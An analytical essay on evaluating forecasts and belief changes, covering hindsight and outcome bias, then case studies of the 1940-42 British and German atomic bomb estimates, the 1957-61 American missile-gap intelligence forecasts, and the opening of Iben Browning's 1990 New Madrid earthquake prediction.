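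Her expected date (the average over all possible dates) also recedes. It is always about 20 years away, so each year without the machine delays it by one year, while inventing the machine would bring it forward by 19. These changes have probabilities of 95% and 5%, so they cancel out on average, but anyone who looks at the record before the machine exists sees only the delays. Augenblick and Rabin show that no sequence of expected values, however erratic, can be shown to be irrational without some information about how uncertain the person was. An investigator who has only a list of expected dates therefore cannot run the test.

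A receding median can still discredit a forecaster who was too confident. Suppose another man said in January 2026 that the machine had a 90% chance of arriving within ten years. The forecaster who assumed 5% a year put the chance at 40%. If the decade passes without the machine, that outcome had a probability of 10% on his view and 60% on hers, so it favours her view by six to one. If he then gives a 90% chance for the next ten years too, he has ignored that evidence. Forecasters can make such disputes easier to settle by saying where their median will be in five years if nothing happens.

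### Judging after the event

Knowing whether a predicted event happened makes it harder to judge what decision-makers should have believed beforehand. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the best-known experiments on this problem. Students in Israel read a short account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then used it to estimate the probabilities of four outcomes. Those who had read that the British won gave that outcome an average probability of 57.2%, compared with 33.8% among those who did not know the result.

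Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four events and sometimes telling the students a false outcome. In all 24, the students who had read that an outcome happened thought it more probable, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Being told an outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it. It also changed which facts seemed important to them. Students who thought the British had won gave more weight to the fact that the officers had learned caution after early defeats than students who thought the Gurkhas had won. People who were asked to ignore the outcome still overestimated what they would have known without it.

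Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. A replication atlas, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success (2021, 890 participants) and two failures (2024 and 2025). Hundreds of other papers have studied hindsight bias in many settings, so the failures are more reason to doubt the size of the effect in these tasks than to doubt that it exists.

Outcomes also affect how people judge a decision even when they know exactly what the risks were. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate a physician's decision to perform a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the decision scored 0.85 on average when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in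 the outcome, the successful version scored 0.70 higher. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of a case, and found a larger effect. It appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

Outcomes are sometimes relevant. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result can be a reasonable clue when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, which is common when archives are incomplete. Outcomes also help to compare forecasters. If one gave an event an 80% chance and another gave it 20%, its occurrence favours the first forecaster's view by four to one. That helps in deciding whom to trust next time, but it cannot show that either forecaster had good reasons.

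An investigator can reduce both biases by reading the documents in chronological order and writing down a judgement at each date. Another way is to argue seriously for an outcome that did not happen, using only what people knew at the time. If this is easy to do, the situation was probably uncertain.

### Forecasts that alter their own outcome

People act on forecasts, and their actions can make the forecasts come true or turn out wrong. A prediction that a bank will fail can start a run on the bank. A prediction that a technology is five years away can attract the investors who make it possible in that time. But a hospital that expects to run out of beds may cancel routine operations and so avoid running out.

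When a forecast changes a decision, the outcome can be useless as evidence of who was right. Suppose a forecaster says a hospital has a 40% chance of running out of beds if it does nothing and a 5% chance if it cancels operations. A critic says the chance is 5% either way. The hospital cancels operations and has enough beds. Both gave that result a 95% probability, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and the result can't show whether the warning was a false alarm or prevented a shortage. Better evidence would come from a similar hospital that did nothing, or from what happened before the cancellations could have had any effect.

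Sometimes no single published probability can be accurate, because people act on the forecast. If a hospital cancels operations whenever the forecast is 20% or more, any forecast that high lowers the true chance to 5%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 40%. The forecaster can avoid this by publishing two probabilities, one if the hospital cancels operations and one if it doesn't. The hospital needs both anyway to decide whether to cancel.

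The same applies to timeline forecasts, but the reaction can take years and is harder to trace. A government might speed up its own weapons programme because it expects a rival to finish in 2030, and the rival might speed up in response. If the rival then finishes in 2030, that is poor evidence that the original forecast was sound.

### A checklist

For any change of belief about a date, an investigator can work through these steps:

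1. Write down the old and new probabilities of the same event by the same date, and divide the new odds by the old to find the likelihood ratio that the change implies.
2. List the evidence the person already had, and give no further weight to anything in the forecast that repeats it.
3. If the forecast contains no new observations, find the step in the analysis that changes the answer, and ask whether the analyst would have published the opposite result.
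4. Trace agreeing forecasts back to their data and methods, and estimate how many independent ones there are.
5. If the median date has moved, work out how far it should have moved simply because time had passed.
6. Judge the belief from documents that existed at the time, including those that favoured a different outcome.
7. Check whether anyone acted on the forecast in a way that changed what happened.

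## The atomic bomb: British and German estimates, 1940 to 1942

British and German physicists entered the Second World War with much the same information. They had read in early 1939 that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, and that this process, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which might split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Their governments had to judge whether anyone could use fission to make a weapon before the war ended. In July 1941 a British committee forecast that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Early in 1942 the German army concluded that neither side would win the war with nuclear weapons.

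### From tonnes to a golf ball

Uranium sustains a chain reaction only if fission produces neutrons at least as fast as the uranium loses them. Neutrons escape through the surface, and a larger lump has less surface for its volume, so a chain reaction requires a minimum mass, called the critical mass. Natural uranium also loses neutrons to absorption, because about 99.3% of it is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons once collisions have slowed them. Only 0.7% is uranium-235, a lighter isotope that splits much more readily.

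Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist at Birmingham, published a formula for the critical mass in 1939. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, he put no numbers into it because physicists knew the relevant quantities only roughly. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) recounts that he expected a bomb to need tonnes of uranium and thought the reaction would die out even then. Around February 1940 his colleague Otto Frisch, who had helped explain fission, asked him what would happen in pure uranium-235.

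The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* begins by explaining why earlier proposals could not produce a bomb. Mixing uranium with water slows the neutrons and makes fission more likely, but each round of fission then takes about a ten-thousandth of a second. The heat bursts the container early in the reaction, the uranium expands, and the neutrons escape, so the explosion is about as powerful as one from ordinary explosives.

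Taking out the uranium-238 removes the need to slow the neutrons. Nobody had measured how pure uranium-235 responds to fast neutrons, but Frisch and Peierls argued from theory that almost every collision would cause a fission. They assumed a cross-section, the target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron, of 10⁻²³ square centimetres (10 barns). At a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, a neutron travels 2.6 cm on average before it hits a nucleus. With 2.3 neutrons from each fission, the critical radius is 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 cm. A sphere of this radius is the size of a golf ball and weighs 600 grams, and they suggested using about a kilogram for a bomb.

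The reaction would also be fast enough. The number of neutrons would grow by a factor of about 2.7 every four billionths of a second, so a good part of the energy would come out before the metal could expand. Frisch and Peierls estimated the energy released as

E = 0.2 M (r²/τ²) (√(r/r₀) − 1),

where M is the mass, r the radius of the sphere, r₀ the critical radius and τ the four billionths of a second. For a sphere of 4.7 kg, with twice the critical radius, this gives 4 × 10²⁰ ergs, or about 10,000 tonnes of TNT. Many copies of the memorandum have a figure a hundred times larger, which *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* (2021) identifies as a transcription error.

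To obtain the uranium-235, they proposed thermal diffusion, in which the lighter isotope in a gas collects near a hot surface. They estimated that 100,000 tubes would produce 100 grams a day, and that separating enough for a bomb would take several months at best.

### How wrong the number was

*Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) gives the critical mass of a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 as 46 kg, 77 times the figure in the memorandum. Neither the suggested one-kilogram bomb nor the 4.7 kg sphere would have exploded.

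Most of the error came from the cross-section. The critical radius is proportional to the distance a neutron travels before a collision, and that distance shrinks as the density or the cross-section grows. Mass is density times volume, so

critical mass ∝ 1 / (density² × cross-section³).

*Novel Time-Independent Model for Determining the Critical Mass of a Fissile Nuclide* reports a fission cross-section for fast neutrons of about 1.2 to 1.3 barns, roughly an eighth of the 10 barns assumed in the memorandum. Critical mass varies with the inverse cube of the cross-section, so this error alone would make the estimated mass about 500 times too small. It was partly offset because the memorandum also used too low a density and ignored scattering, which keeps neutrons inside the metal for longer.

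Better evidence existed in 1940. The American physicist Merle Tuve had measured a much smaller cross-section, and James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, realised from this that the critical mass had to be larger. Frisch and Peierls seem not to have known of Tuve's result. In the non-technical half of the memorandum, they told the government that the critical size was the only uncertainty in their conclusions, though they were "fairly confident" that it was about a pound. They added that separating a small amount of uranium-235 would settle the question.

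Underestimating the critical mass did little harm to the argument. An aircraft can carry 46 kg, and a plant that makes 100 grams a day would produce that much in 15 months, compared with six days for 600 grams. A government could build a bigger plant or wait longer. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), a re-analysis of the physics, finds the critical mass far too low but the analysis "fundamentally sound". The memorandum was more seriously wrong about how to separate the isotopes, as German chemists soon discovered.

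### The MAUD Committee's date and price

The memorandum led the British government to set up a committee in mid-1940, code-named MAUD and chaired by the physicist George Thomson, to examine uranium-235 and the ways of separating it. Its remit also covered reactors (*The atomic bomb*, 2026). The MAUD Committee (1941) began "with more skepticism than belief" and spent about a year on experiments and calculations.

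By July 1941 the committee had concluded that a bomb was possible, even though each would contain about 25 lb (11 kg) of uranium-235, 19 times the critical mass given in the memorandum. Each bomb would be as destructive as 1,800 tons of TNT. A plant producing a kilogram of uranium-235 a day, enough for about three bombs a month, would cost roughly £5 million. The committee had replaced thermal diffusion with a method that pushes a uranium gas through very fine gauzes.

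The committee took its date from the chemical company ICI, which had consulted an engineer at Metropolitan-Vickers and expected to have enough uranium-235 for one bomb by the end of 1943. The estimate assumed no major unforeseen difficulties, so it was closer to a best case than to a median. It also depended on an immediate start. The committee wrote that to have a bomb in about two years, the government had to begin planning a factory right away, but could delay large spending until engineers had tested a 20-stage model of the separation plant.

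### The American decision

The United States had sponsored uranium research since October 1939, when President Roosevelt appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs. In May 1941 a review committee of the National Academy of Sciences, under the physicist Arthur Compton, forecast when the research might become useful in war. The review committee expected that radioactive material to scatter over enemy territory could not be ready before 1943, and that power for ships would take at least three years from the first chain reaction. Compton wrote in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that atomic bombs "can hardly be anticipated before 1945".

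The committee still wanted a strong effort over the next six months and another review in about November. But it wanted most of the effort to go into a chain reaction in ordinary uranium. It advised continuing work on isotope separation with less urgency. It described fission mainly as an effect of slow neutrons and gave no critical mass for a bomb.

A second Academy report, on 11 July, disappointed Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American military research. *The Manhattan Project*, an official American history, says that several days later he and his deputy James Conant received a draft of the MAUD report, which argued that fast neutrons could produce an explosion in purified uranium-235. Bush asked Compton for a third review, this time with specific questions about critical mass and destructive power. The Department of Energy says he did so partly to check the British results.

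He did not wait for the answers before briefing Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace on 9 October 1941. He summarised the British findings, discussed the cost and duration of a bomb project, and stressed how uncertain it all was. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* records that Roosevelt told him to move as quickly as possible, but not to go beyond research and development without further permission.

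Compton's third review (National Academy of Sciences, 1941), dated 6 November, estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kg of uranium, that it would take three or four years if the country made every possible effort, and that a separation plant would cost $50 million to $100 million. The range of masses was wide because the committee used two possible values for the cross-section, 3 barns and 0.5 barns; the modern value lies between them. The committee considered the larger value more probable but thought the difference unimportant for the decision, because a bomb that needed more uranium would also be more destructive.

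Bush sent the review to Roosevelt on 27 November. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor ten days later, and in January 1942 Roosevelt returned the report with a handwritten "OK". By March he wanted the work pushed with regard to time as well as development, and he called time "very much of the essence" (Roosevelt, 1942, *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*).

### Would the programme have grown anyway?

The MAUD report passes the hoop test easily, since Bush had it almost three months before he saw Roosevelt. Bush also presented the British findings before his own reviewers had finished and changed the questions he asked them, which comes closer to a smoking gun. The reviewers' answers are further evidence of the report's influence, because in November they based their whole calculation on fast neutrons in pure uranium-235, which they had hardly considered in May.

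The Americans had other reasons to expand their work. The May review had already recommended more money and another review in November. The British had some influence even on the May review, because Compton knew that some British experts expected quicker results than he did. The November reviewers attributed the new urgency to American progress in separating isotopes, and could cite critical-size calculations by Enrico Fermi and others who had worked independently. The attack on Pearl Harbor would have made money easier to get whatever the British had written.

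Without the MAUD report, the American programme would probably still have grown at some point in 1942, but later than it did and with less emphasis on uranium-235 at first. A delay of several months seems a fair guess. The Americans had moved slowly on their own. Szilard (1944), in *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, complained that they had probably lost a large early lead because of the administrators' mistaken attitude to scientists, although Leo Szilard was one of those scientists and hardly neutral. A delay of several months would have mattered a great deal, since the first test took place in July 1945 and Japan surrendered in August.

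The British report also deserves less credit for the factories than for the research. Roosevelt's approval in October 1941 was easy to reverse. He committed the country to production only after it had entered the war, and by then he had an American estimate as well as a British one.

### What the German army decided

German physicists had the central idea before Frisch and Peierls did. In December 1939 Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist still in Germany, told the German Army Ordnance Office that pure uranium-235 would make an explosive many times more powerful than any existing one. In July 1940 his colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker described a second route, in which a reactor would turn uranium-238 into a new element, now called plutonium, that would also explode and be easier to separate. The historian Mark Walker (2005), in *Eine Waffenschmiede?* ("A Weapons Forge?"), reconstructs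 this work from the physicists' reports, some of which had only recently come back from Russian archives.

Neither route went well. Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth spent a year and a half trying to separate uranium isotopes by thermal diffusion, the method proposed in the British memorandum, and gave up in the spring of 1941. Reactor experiments needed heavy water, which slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and the Norwegian plant that supplied it could not make enough.

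On 5 December 1941, with the advance into the Soviet Union stalled, Army Ordnance called in the directors of the institutes and asked when atomic weapons would be ready and whether they could affect the outcome of the war. The army had not asked for a date in the previous two years. Heisenberg's progress report from the week before had been vague about dates and had not mentioned explosives. He thought a large reactor experiment could take place about two months after the uranium metal was delivered, but he did not expect large-scale production of heavy water in Germany in 1942 without many more workers.

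A German army survey in February 1942 put the amount of fissile material needed for an explosion at probably 10 to 100 kg. It said that complete separation of the uranium isotopes was certainly possible in principle but technically very difficult. Army Ordnance concluded that nuclear weapons would not win the war for anyone and handed the project to civilians.

| Estimate | Uranium-235 needed | When a bomb might be ready |
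|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | 0.6 kg (critical mass) | Several months to separate the material, at best |
| Compton, May 1941 | No figure | Hardly before 1945 |
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | 11 kg per bomb | Material for the first by the end of 1943 |
| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | 2–100 kg | Three or four years, with every possible effort |
| German army survey, February 1942 | Probably 10–100 kg | No date |

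The German and American ranges are almost the same, so a difference over the critical mass can't explain why the two governments decided differently.

On 4 June 1942, Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that explosives a million times more effective than existing ones might one day be possible. He said the time needed to develop a reactor depended mostly on materials, especially heavy water, and that if the war with America lasted several more years, atomic energy might suddenly play a decisive part in it. He gave no year for a bomb. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* attributes the end of the idea of a German bomb to Heisenberg's scepticism at this meeting. In Walker's chronology, the army had given up months earlier, and Speer supported a modest reactor project when he could have revived the larger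 one.

### Calculation, resources or intent

Historians have argued about Heisenberg's part in this since the war. Paul Lawrence Rose, in a 1998 book that Walker summarises, portrays him as a Nazi sympathiser who failed through scientific incompetence. The best evidence for a failure of calculation comes from Farm Hall, the English house where the British secretly recorded captured German physicists in 1945. After the news of Hiroshima, Heisenberg's first explanation of the bomb was badly wrong, but he soon worked out the critical mass correctly. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* reports that Hans Bethe, a physicist on the American project, inferred from this that Heisenberg had not worked on a bomb and could have found the answer earlier if he had tried. Whatever Heisenberg believed, an inflated critical mass can't have deterred the army, because its own survey gave a reasonable range in February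 1942.

Thomas Powers argued in 1993 that Heisenberg deliberately kept the weapon from Hitler. Powers relies partly on a message, received in the United States in April 1941, that Heisenberg was delaying the work as much as he could. Walker finds no delay in the well-documented record, although he thinks Heisenberg could have pushed harder for weapons. The strong version of Powers's claim, that Heisenberg concealed the possibility of a bomb, also fails a hoop test, because he told an audience of senior officials in February 1942 that pure uranium-235 was an explosive of unimaginable power.

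A milder version is harder to rule out. Klaus Gottstein, a Munich physicist, argues in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) that Heisenberg refrained from calculating a precise critical mass and was relieved when the decision spared him a moral choice. His relief fits almost any account of why the army decided as it did. But Heisenberg gave Speer neither a date nor a cost estimate. A physicist who wanted a bomb might have offered both, as the MAUD Committee did to the British government.

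Walker thinks the state of the war mattered most. Until late 1941, most Germans thought they had nearly won and needed no new weapons. After that, Germany was fighting a war of attrition with too few workers and materials, and the army wanted results quickly. This explanation fits the timing best, because the army asked for a timetable just as its advance failed and made its decision within about three months.

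### Were the changes of belief justified?

A British official who believed in early 1940 that a bomb would need tonnes of uranium had good reason to dismiss the idea. The memorandum introduced an identifiable new step, the use of fast neutrons in pure uranium-235, though it gave him no new observation. Without that step, the estimate goes back to tonnes. If he raised his probability of a bomb within five years from 1% to 20%, the implied likelihood ratio would be about 25, which seems fair for an argument that removed the main objection. A move to 90% would imply a ratio of almost 900, far too much when nobody had separated a useful amount of the isotope or measured how it behaved. Setting up a sceptical committee was about the right response.

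The end-of-1943 forecast had weaker support than the claim that a bomb was possible. Compton's May estimate of 1945 or later turned out to be right. We can't directly compare its accuracy with that of ICI's date, because nobody started building the British plant in 1941, but a planner would have done better to treat 1943 as the earliest possible date.

The German army's belief about its own prospects was also reasonable. Separation had failed once, heavy water was scarce, and the country was short of almost everything a large plant would need. The army had much less evidence for its belief about Germany's enemies. Heisenberg told Speer that many of the best American laboratories were working on the problem, and the record contains no serious German estimate of what they could do. The forecast held narrowly for the war in Europe, since Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the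 first American test.

The two sides also differed in what it took to justify a bomb programme. Compton's May report considered a struggle that might last a decade or more, in which a bomb that arrived in 1945 would be worth having. Such a bomb was useless to the German army, which needed help within a year or two. The Allies also feared a German bomb, and Frisch and Peierls thought the best reply to one was the threat of another. The evidence for a German bomb was thin. The MAUD Committee knew that Germany had gone to great trouble to obtain heavy water, but it thought heavy water had little immediate use in war. Still, the possible loss was so great that even a small probability of a German bomb could justify a large Allied programme.

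Frisch and Peierls were as expert as anyone in nuclear physics, but they were outsiders to the war effort. They were Jewish refugees at a provincial university and had no part in military planning. They admitted that they lacked the experience to estimate the cost of a large chemical plant and did not "feel competent" to judge the bomb's strategic value. Yet their largest numerical error was in nuclear physics, and *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* credits them with anticipating aspects of the Cold War.

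## The missile gap: American forecasts of Soviet missiles, 1957 to 1961

The Allies built an atomic bomb partly because they knew too little about Germany's programme to rule out a German bomb. Fifteen years later, the United States knew about as little about Soviet missiles. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Over the next three months it launched the first two satellites, Sputnik I and II. Many Americans came to expect that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, an expected lead they called the missile gap. In February 1960 American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 ICBM launchers by mid-1961, but the actual number turned out to be four.

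### The estimates and the outcome

The government's main forecasts were National Intelligence Estimates. The CIA, the State Department and the intelligence branches of the armed services prepared them together, and an agency that disagreed could put its own figures in a footnote. The series below begins with the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), issued two months after Sputnik I.

| Date of estimate | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
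|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 (missiles) | 100–500 | 100–500 | 500 | – |
| November 1958 (missiles) | 10–100 | 100–500 | 100–500 | – |
| February 1960 | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | – | 150 | – | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | – | 200 | – | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | – | 50 | – | 200 |
| June 1961 | – | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
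| June 1961, Air Force | – | At least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | – | A few | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | – | 10–25 (in September) | – | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | – | 50 | 100 | 250 |
| **Launchers later found** | **4** | **4** | **38** | **91** |

The first two rows give the number of missiles the Soviets could have by each date, and the other rows give the number of launchers. The last row comes from a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*. The February 1960 forecast was at least 35 times too high for mid-1961 and about four or five times too high for mid-1963. By September 1961, the agencies' range for mid-1963 included the actual number.

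### Where the numbers came from

In December 1957 the agencies knew of four launches from the Soviet ICBM test range at Tyuratam, two of which had carried satellites. They knew much more about shorter-range missiles. The Soviets had fired at least 300 of these since mid-1953, including 22 in a single month. But the agencies had no direct evidence of ICBM production or launch sites.

The agencies therefore asked what size of missile force the Soviet economy could support. They took 500 missiles as a "substantial" force, assumed that production could peak at about 40 a month, and estimated the cost of several ways of basing them, including 50 trains with ten missiles each. They estimated that the whole force would cost between $2.2 billion and $3.5 billion, which the Soviet Union could afford. They concluded that it could have its first ten missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and 500 two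 or three years after that. The agencies said they had chosen 500 arbitrarily, but they didn't say until page 22 that they had no evidence that the Soviets planned such a force. Readers could easily take the conclusions as a forecast of what the Soviets would do.

The agencies had expected three or four test firings a month, but far fewer took place. In the United States Intelligence Board's *Status of the Soviet ICBM Development Program* (1958), a committee of missile analysts admitted this error and moved the forecast date for the first ten missiles to late 1959, but still predicted a rapid build-up afterwards. The committee also argued that early work on factories and launch sites would probably be too small for American intelligence to detect, which made it hard to treat a lack of sightings as evidence against the forecast.

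The next correction came from a panel of missile engineers and officers under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. In November 1958 the panel had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by the following July. When it met again in August 1959, it counted 15 and concluded that the Soviets were working at a deliberate pace. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, issued in February 1960, accepted that there was no crash programme. Analysts still had to guess what the Soviets wanted, so they calculated how many missiles an attack on American bomber bases and missile sites would need. According to Parkinson and Potter, the resulting range matched the output of one factory at the low end and two at the high end.

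The American forecasters' main mistake was to assume that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6, their first ICBM, in large numbers. It was huge and awkward to handle, and around 1958 the Soviet leaders apparently decided to build only a few and wait for a better missile. The Americans did not know this, and they took the continuing SS-6 tests as their strongest evidence that a large deployment was coming. But the Soviets would also have tested the missile if they planned to deploy only a few, so the tests were weak evidence of how many they would build.

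### Why the agencies disagreed

By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on one forecast. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* set out three possible Soviet programmes. The Director of Central Intelligence chose the middle one, the Air Force the largest, and the Army and Navy the smallest. The State Department's view lay mostly between the Director's and the Air Force's. According to CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the Director's choice meant 150 missiles on launchers in mid-1961, the Air Force's 200, and the Army and Navy's 50.

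The Air Force believed that the Soviets wanted decisive military superiority and so would build whatever that required. The Army argued that the search had not positively identified any operational launch site, and it thought that setting this negative evidence aside led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

The Army's argument was potentially very strong. In CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961), the agencies thought that 50 to 100 launchers would mean 10 to 15 launch complexes. They believed they had reasonably good evidence for two to four, but could not confirm any outside the test range. If they had a 30% chance of confirming each complex that existed, they would miss all of ten complexes about 3% of the time, but would miss a single complex 70% of the time. Confirming none would then favour one complex over ten by about 25 to 1. If the chance of confirming each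 complex was only 10%, the ratio would fall to about 2.6 to 1, and it would fall further if the same clouds or secrecy hid several complexes at once. The agencies did not know how good their search was, but at either rate, the failure to confirm a site was a reason to lower the estimate.

Each service's view also suited its budget interests. The Air Force ran the bombers and the American ICBMs, so a large Soviet force strengthened its case for money. The Army and Navy competed with it for the same budget, so a small Soviet force helped them. These interests are a reason to distrust all three services, but the Army's argument about missing sites was still sound.

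### The panel, the senator and the columnist

President Eisenhower set up the Gaither panel in the spring of 1957 to study fallout shelters. Its members, led at first by the lawyer H. Rowan Gaither, extended the study to nuclear defence as a whole. They reported on 7 November, four days after the launch of Sputnik II, and warned that the Soviet missile threat could become critical by 1959 or early 1960. They recommended more missiles, bombers that could take off faster, and a national shelter programme.

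The panel saw secret intelligence but gathered none. Its main contribution was an analysis of the American bombers, which were parked at a limited number of bases and might not take off in time after a warning. Even a modest number of missiles could destroy many of them. In terms of the cost-loss rule, the panel showed that the loss from a surprise attack could be larger than people had assumed, but it gave much less reason to expect Soviet missiles sooner.

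Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Secretary of the Air Force, told Eisenhower in 1958 that the intelligence agencies were underestimating the Soviet programme. He relied partly on an executive at Convair, the company that made the American Atlas ICBM. In a review that November, the missile analysts considered whether the Soviets might have hidden test firings, which would have supported Symington's claim. They thought this improbable, and had exceptionally high confidence that they had detected every launch from Tyuratam since November 1957.

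The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop published year-by-year forecasts of a much larger Soviet lead than the official estimates predicted. He had good contacts in Washington but no independent observations. Anyone who knew the official estimates had little reason to change their mind after reading him, but most of his readers did not know them.

The critics did help in one way, by prompting work that helped to correct the estimates. In January 1960 senators questioned Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, for most of a day about why the estimates had fallen. Parkinson and Potter describe him as angry afterwards, and he immediately ordered more work on Soviet deployment. At the time, the CIA's intelligence directorate had the equivalent of only 10 to 12 full-time analysts working on it. The extra work helped to show that the new estimates were too high, although the senators had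 mostly suspected that they were too low.

### Which American decisions changed

Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, report that the Soviet ICBM test and the Sputniks of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. The dates mostly fit that explanation.

The forecasts can't explain why American bombers were first put on alert, because the Air Force began keeping some ready for rapid take-off at the start of October 1957, days before Sputnik I. The Gaither panel may have helped to extend the practice. The Navy had been developing Polaris, a missile that submarines could fire from under water, since 1956, and sped up the work after Sputnik. Early in 1958, the Air Force won approval to develop Minuteman, a solid-fuel ICBM that crews could launch quickly from underground silos. It's hard to tell how much the December estimate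 influenced either decision, since Sputnik had already made Congress willing to pay for missiles.

Rivalry between the services helps explain why the United States paid for so many missiles at once, but the services had been rivals for years, so it can't by itself explain the surge after 1957. The 1960 election came too late to explain that surge, though it may have affected what followed. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap and won so narrowly that almost any issue could have decided the election, but nobody has shown that the missile gap did.

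In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to speed up Polaris, expand the capacity to produce Minuteman and put more bombers on alert. A month earlier his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters that there was no missile gap, although the intelligence agencies had not yet revised their estimates. Kennedy had campaigned on the gap, and the forecasts had probably helped to make a larger force one of his promises. All three programmes would probably have gone ahead without the forecasts, perhaps more slowly and with fewer missiles.

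### What the satellites changed

American satellites first returned photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960. By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They had found five confirmed or possible launch complexes, two of them in places nobody had suspected, and many of the suspected places were empty. CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the estimate to 10 to 25 ICBM launchers. Parkinson and Potter also credit spies and intercepted communications for the revision. The estimate of 250 to 300 medium-range launchers, most of them within reach of Europe, hardly changed.

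The United States continued its build-up after the new estimate, eventually deploying 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris submarines. Kennedy had dropped some planned Titan ICBMs and cut back the B-70 bomber in March 1961, six months before the estimate, so the satellite evidence behind it cannot have caused those cuts. He cancelled Skybolt, a bomber-launched missile, at the end of 1962, mainly because of its cost and failed tests. Bird and Bird say that the corrected estimate gave the government a basis for reorganising weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963. That may have helped to limit the final numbers.

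One reason is that the new weapons were useful even without a gap. A fairly small Soviet force could threaten bombers on open airfields, while the agencies had calculated in June 1961 that the Soviets would need several thousand launchers to be reasonably sure of destroying the planned American silos. Another reason is that the September estimate mostly moved the expected threat to a later date. The agencies still believed that the Soviets wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practical, and thought the Soviets could add 100 or even 150 a year from about 1963.

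Politics also made it hard to order fewer missiles. Late in 1961 some White House advisers argued for fewer Minuteman missiles than McNamara proposed, but the Air Force wanted many more, and Kennedy, who had promised to close the missile gap, could not easily tell Congress that it had never existed. By then companies also had contracts and the services had plans, so a correction that would have been decisive in 1957 was harder to act on.

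The Soviets built a large missile force later in the 1960s. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that American estimates from that period tended to be too low, because analysts had not recognised how much the Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missiles. The Soviet build-up does not vindicate the earlier forecasts, because it was at least partly a response to an American build-up that those forecasts had encouraged.

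### How much alarm the evidence justified

The United States had good reason for caution in December 1957. The Soviets had tested an ICBM and launched two satellites before the United States had launched one, and their tests of shorter-range missiles showed that they could handle missiles quickly and reliably. Their earlier claims about missile tests had usually been true. The Soviet Union was so closed that a large programme might have stayed hidden. A hardened Soviet launch site would take an estimated 18 to 24 months to build, and American countermeasures also took years, so waiting for proof could have left too little time to respond.

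Even a small chance of losing most of the bombers justified keeping some of them ready to fly, especially since the Air Force could later reduce the number on alert. A large missile force cost far more and was harder to undo, so it needed either stronger evidence or a justification that did not depend on how many missiles the Soviets had. Polaris and Minuteman missiles had one, because they were much harder to destroy than parked bombers.

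The evidence gave much less support to 500 missiles as a prediction. The agencies had recently made a similar mistake about aircraft. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* recounts that at a 1955 display the Soviets apparently flew the same ten bombers past the stand more than once. American analysts inferred a force of up to 40, and then overestimated Soviet bomber production until the end of 1957. Anyone who knew this history should have been more suspicious of another projection based on a few sightings and a large industrial capacity.

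The case for alarm should have weakened by 1960, since the Soviets had tested fewer missiles than expected and the search for launch sites had confirmed none. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and the CIA accepted this as fact in a paper that June. But the claim deserved little weight, because he had good reason to make it whether or not it was true. It is easier than usual to judge this without hindsight bias, because the Army had argued in writing for a lower figure in August 1960, more than a year before the photographs settled the question.

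## Iben Browning's earthquake prediction for New Madrid, 1990

Iben Browning predicted a major earthquake in the central United States for about 3 December 1990. He had no evidence comparable to the missile tests that American agencies were watching when they badly overestimated the Soviet missile force. Schools closed in five states and Missouri homeowners spent nearly $22 million on earthquake insurance, but the earthquake did not happen.

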